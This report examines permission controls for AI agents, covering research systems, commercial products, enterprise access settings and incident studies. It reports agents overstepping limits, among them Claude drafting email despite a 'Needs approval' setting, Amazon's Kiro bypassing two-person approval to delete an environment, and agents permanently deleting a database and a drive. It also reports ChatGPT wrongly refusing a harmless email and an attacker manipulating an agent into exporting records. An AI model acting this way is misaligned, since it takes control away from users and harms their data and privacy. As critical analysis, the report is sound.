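| Any code the user cares to write | 1 | None |

AC4A appears twice because it accepts both plain language and fixed options. Nine of the research systems can use the user's choice exactly as entered, seven can have a model predict the policy, and four can have a model translate it.

Twelve of the 21 systems reduce the effort of setting limits, eleven state their policies in a formal language or another precise form, and twelve use deterministic enforcement. Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully combines all three. That may be slightly too strong, because they list one system, FORGE, in all three groups. Its users write rules in plain language, a model translates them, and ordinary code enforces the result. None of the five commercial agents came close to this combination.

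### Five commercial agents, setting by setting

Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They gave each one access to a Gmail account or a folder, if the product allowed it, and tried the same tasks under every available setting. They then revoked access and checked whether the agent could still reach the account or folder. The products are closed, so the researchers could see what each one did but not always why.

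ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings. It opened Gmail without asking for permission, although chat mode needed permission to do so.

Codex's automated review was optional, but the setting applied to every tool in a session, so a user couldn't leave file edits to the reviewer and still personally approve each email.

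Claude's chatbot had three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Researchers found that Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the setting was "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

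Few users would have refused the draft, since the researchers had asked for an email and an unsent draft does little harm. The more serious problem is that the setting didn't work as its name implied, and the only stricter choice was to block the tool. A user who chose "Needs approval" to keep a decision for themselves had no way of knowing that a model might make it instead.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced automated review as the default in most Claude apps, but the announcement doesn't cover what happens to a tool that the user has set to "Needs approval". In Claude Code, an "ask" rule still forces a prompt. The other apps would need to do the same for tools set to "Needs approval" for that name to be accurate.

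### Taking access back

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asks before it reads or deletes files in a folder. Michael and Roesner found that users couldn't withdraw that permission once they had given it. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had access if the user reopened it. A warning in the app had suggested that the permission would end with the task. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to end access permanently were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

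The risk is limited because somebody has to reopen the old session. Research systems often give users less control. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

Revoking access also doesn't delete copies that were already made. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 GitHub projects after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The material included passwords and keys, which the owners would have had to replace.

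Stopping an agent may not revoke its access. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to build a fast shutdown that "actually invalidates credentials and tokens". Otherwise, anyone who has obtained a token can keep using it after the agent stops.

### Features built into phones, desktops and office software

Windows 11 gives AI agents no access by default to the Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. According to Windows Report's *Windows 11 AI File Access Triggers Backlash, Microsoft Adds Consent Prompts*, the system asks the user when an agent requests access to files in these folders, and the user can manage each agent's permissions separately. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. But these folders are broad units for permissions, since a Documents folder may contain years of bank statements alongside the one letter the agent needs.

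An off switch does not always disable everything it appears to cover. In *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), Microsoft told administrators that two of its own agents would remain available to everyone with a Copilot licence, even in organisations that had disabled Copilot agents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that ChatGPT addressed individual users by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, including users who had turned off memory and personalisation.

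Asking the feature what it can access isn't reliable either. In another of their cases, Snapchat's My AI told a user it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. The phone's permission page is a better source.

### Agents that work between conversations

The controls matter more when an agent keeps working while the user is away. When OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, in September 2026, CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that they can arrange meetings and travel. Each dot has its own computer and works with the apps the user connects.

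OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* describes how users choose what a dot may do on its own, review its work and pause it at any time. Users can also set standing preferences, called Custom Rules, and a separate check happens before a dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A separate computer helps protect files on the user's own machine, but not a connected mailbox. Pausing helps only if the user notices a problem in time, which is less likely with an agent designed to work unattended.

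OpenAI has put a stricter check on spending. ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November for US subscribers to its Pro plan, gives a Dots AI agent a payment token instead of the user's card details. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and confirms with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

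The face scan is useful because an agent that can click a button still can't supply the user's face. But users can scan without reading the total, and they may come to scan as automatically as they click "allow". OpenAI also expects users to delegate more of the process over time. If users no longer have to scan for each purchase, the protection will depend on spending limits and standing rules.

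A check at checkout also doesn't control what an agent tells people. In September 2026, according to a Guardian report that Michael and Roesner cite, Meta's personal agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, and a buyer went to his house. Sellers sometimes give buyers an address, so a complete ban on sharing it would block some sales the user wants. But a general permission to message buyers is too broad, because it lets the agent choose when to disclose the address and to whom. The user needed a control for that one piece of information and that one recipient, like the prompt that Stanley and colleagues' GAAP shows before each new disclosure.

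### Limits that an employer or vendor sets

At work, someone other than the user often decides what an agent may do. According to Collab365's *Microsoft centralizes access controls for workplace AI agents*, an administrator can offer agents in Microsoft 365 to everyone, nobody or selected staff. For agents that employees build with Copilot, the administrator can also set whether staff may share them with anyone in the organisation, only with named people or groups, or not at all. According to Collab365's *Microsoft gives tenant admins control over who can receive Copilot agents*, sharing an agent with specific people automatically gives them access to the SharePoint files tied to it. Employees may therefore share documents without meaning to.

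Vendors also limit which permissions users can grant. By default, Microsoft requires an administrator's consent before an app receives the most dangerous permissions, but employees can still approve some read-only ones, as Petri's *The Agents Entra Can’t See* explains. From June 2026, Microsoft's default policy stopped employees from approving eight more, including permissions to read a user's tasks and the list of people they deal with most, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*. This protects employees who would have clicked "accept", but makes others wait for an administrator.

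Users have no setting to change some vendor limits. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email worded like a common prompt injection, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks. The refusal was a mistake, since the email was harmless and the user had requested it, but it was less risky than an automatic approval.

Administrators also help determine which defaults users get. Dots became available by default in eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces on 18 November unless the administrator opted out. Anthropic emails Enterprise administrators before automated review becomes their organisation's default. One customer, Garner Health, has already made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. An employer can reasonably decide how agents handle its own files, but that decision doesn't mean each employee has consented to what an agent does with their personal messages.

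The way an agent signs in also affects how long its access lasts. Microsoft distinguishes three ways. An agent acting for a user has access only at the time of a request. An agent acting as an application has the permissions assigned to that application. An agent with its own user identity can join a team's chats and documents as a colleague would, and its access persists and accumulates. An employee who asks such an agent for help with one document may not know what else other people have shared with it.

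### Tightening access during a task

Microsoft has begun to address access that becomes too broad after a task has started. On 19 October, Abdo's *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026) announced controls that let organisations contain an agent's risk and keep adjusting its protection. Abdo reasons that an agent may read untrusted material or stray from its assignment, so the access that suited it at the start may no longer be appropriate.

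EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes a scheme with three parts. Dynamic Permissions limit an agent's access to its task and the time the task takes. Dynamic Agent Risk keeps reassessing the agent's risk based on its activity and signals from elsewhere in the company's systems. Dynamic Conditional Access uses that assessment to narrow the agent's access or require a person's approval. At the highest risk levels, the company can isolate or stop the agent.

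If the flight errand happened at work, the assistant could start with permission to read and send mail and edit the calendar. After it opened the stranger's message, a higher risk score could take away its permission to send mail but let it keep reading. It could still find the flight but not email the bank statement. This works only if the score rises before the statement goes out, and one email with an attachment may look ordinary.

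Microsoft cautions that its systems can record an agent as high risk and still issue it tokens, unless the company using them has a policy that blocks high-risk agents.

An agent can't receive access rights that the employee lacks, but the employee's own rights may still be far too broad for an agent. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated the environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

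Dynamic Permissions was in preview by 17 November. Its separation-of-duties rules keep one party from holding powers meant for two (Bradley, 2026, *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*). These rules address the kind of failure in the Kiro case, but the controls are for company security teams, which people using a personal assistant at home usually don't have.

### What users could know, see, stop and undo

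Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed 695 incidents from two public collections of AI failures. In 453, the user was involved in each of the system's actions, and in the other 242 the system acted on its own between the user's interventions. The researchers identified 12 kinds of failure, and the table shows the eight most relevant to permissions. One incident can appear in several rows.

| What the user couldn't do | Kind of failure | User involved throughout (453) | System acted alone (242) |
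|---|---|---|---|
| Know | It went beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Know | Old permissions carried over into new activities | 16 | 28 |
| See | The user couldn't tell what it was doing | 19 | 19 |
| See | An error went unnoticed until it affected something else | 114 | 38 |
| Stop | The user had no easy way to pause or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| Stop | The problem was visible, but too late to prevent | 6 | 54 |
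| Stop | An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
| Undo | Nobody could properly repair the result | 22 | 20 |

The clearest difference is that users saw the problem too late to prevent it in 22% of the incidents where the system acted alone, compared with about 1% of the others. These figures come from reported incidents, so they don't measure how often products fail. The collections also favour severe cases and English-language news. The incidents in which agents acted more independently are mostly recent, so some of the difference may reflect changes in the products or in what journalists covered.

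One incident involved nearly all of these problems. A coding agent running in the editor Cursor was doing a routine job in a test environment for the company PocketOS. It used a token issued for managing web domains. The token could also delete live data, though nothing made this obvious. The agent deleted the company's live database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds, so even someone watching the screen would have had little chance to stop it. Without those backups, the company couldn't recover its data in the usual way.

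A log doesn't help much once data has left. At a financial firm, an attacker phrased a request as routine administration and got an agent to export 45,000 customer records. The system logged the export only after the data was gone. The log could help the firm work out whom to warn, but requiring approval before the export might have prevented it.

Users who regained control often had to act outside the product. When an Amazon Alexa speaker began playing loud music at two in the morning in an empty German flat, its owner couldn't stop it from his phone, and police had to go in and unplug it. Summer Yue had to run to her computer to stop OpenClaw from deleting her email. When companies restricted a faulty feature, they often restricted it for everyone. Figma, for example, switched off a whole design tool after it kept producing copies of Apple's Weather app.

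Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that users need more controls between handing over a task completely and shutting the agent off. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an earlier agent, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. If he had been able to limit it to searching, it would have given him a list of prices instead.

All 12 kinds of failure also occurred when users took part at every step, so staying involved doesn't eliminate them. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because they derived their categories from a collection made up mostly of such cases. Still, the one action that matters may lack an approval step, or the user may have stopped reading the approval requests.

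A way to undo an agent's actions has to be in place before it starts. While Claude Cowork was tidying a desktop, the user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Google's Antigravity was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted an entire drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The user could have restored them easily if the agent had been able only to move files to the bin, not delete them permanently.
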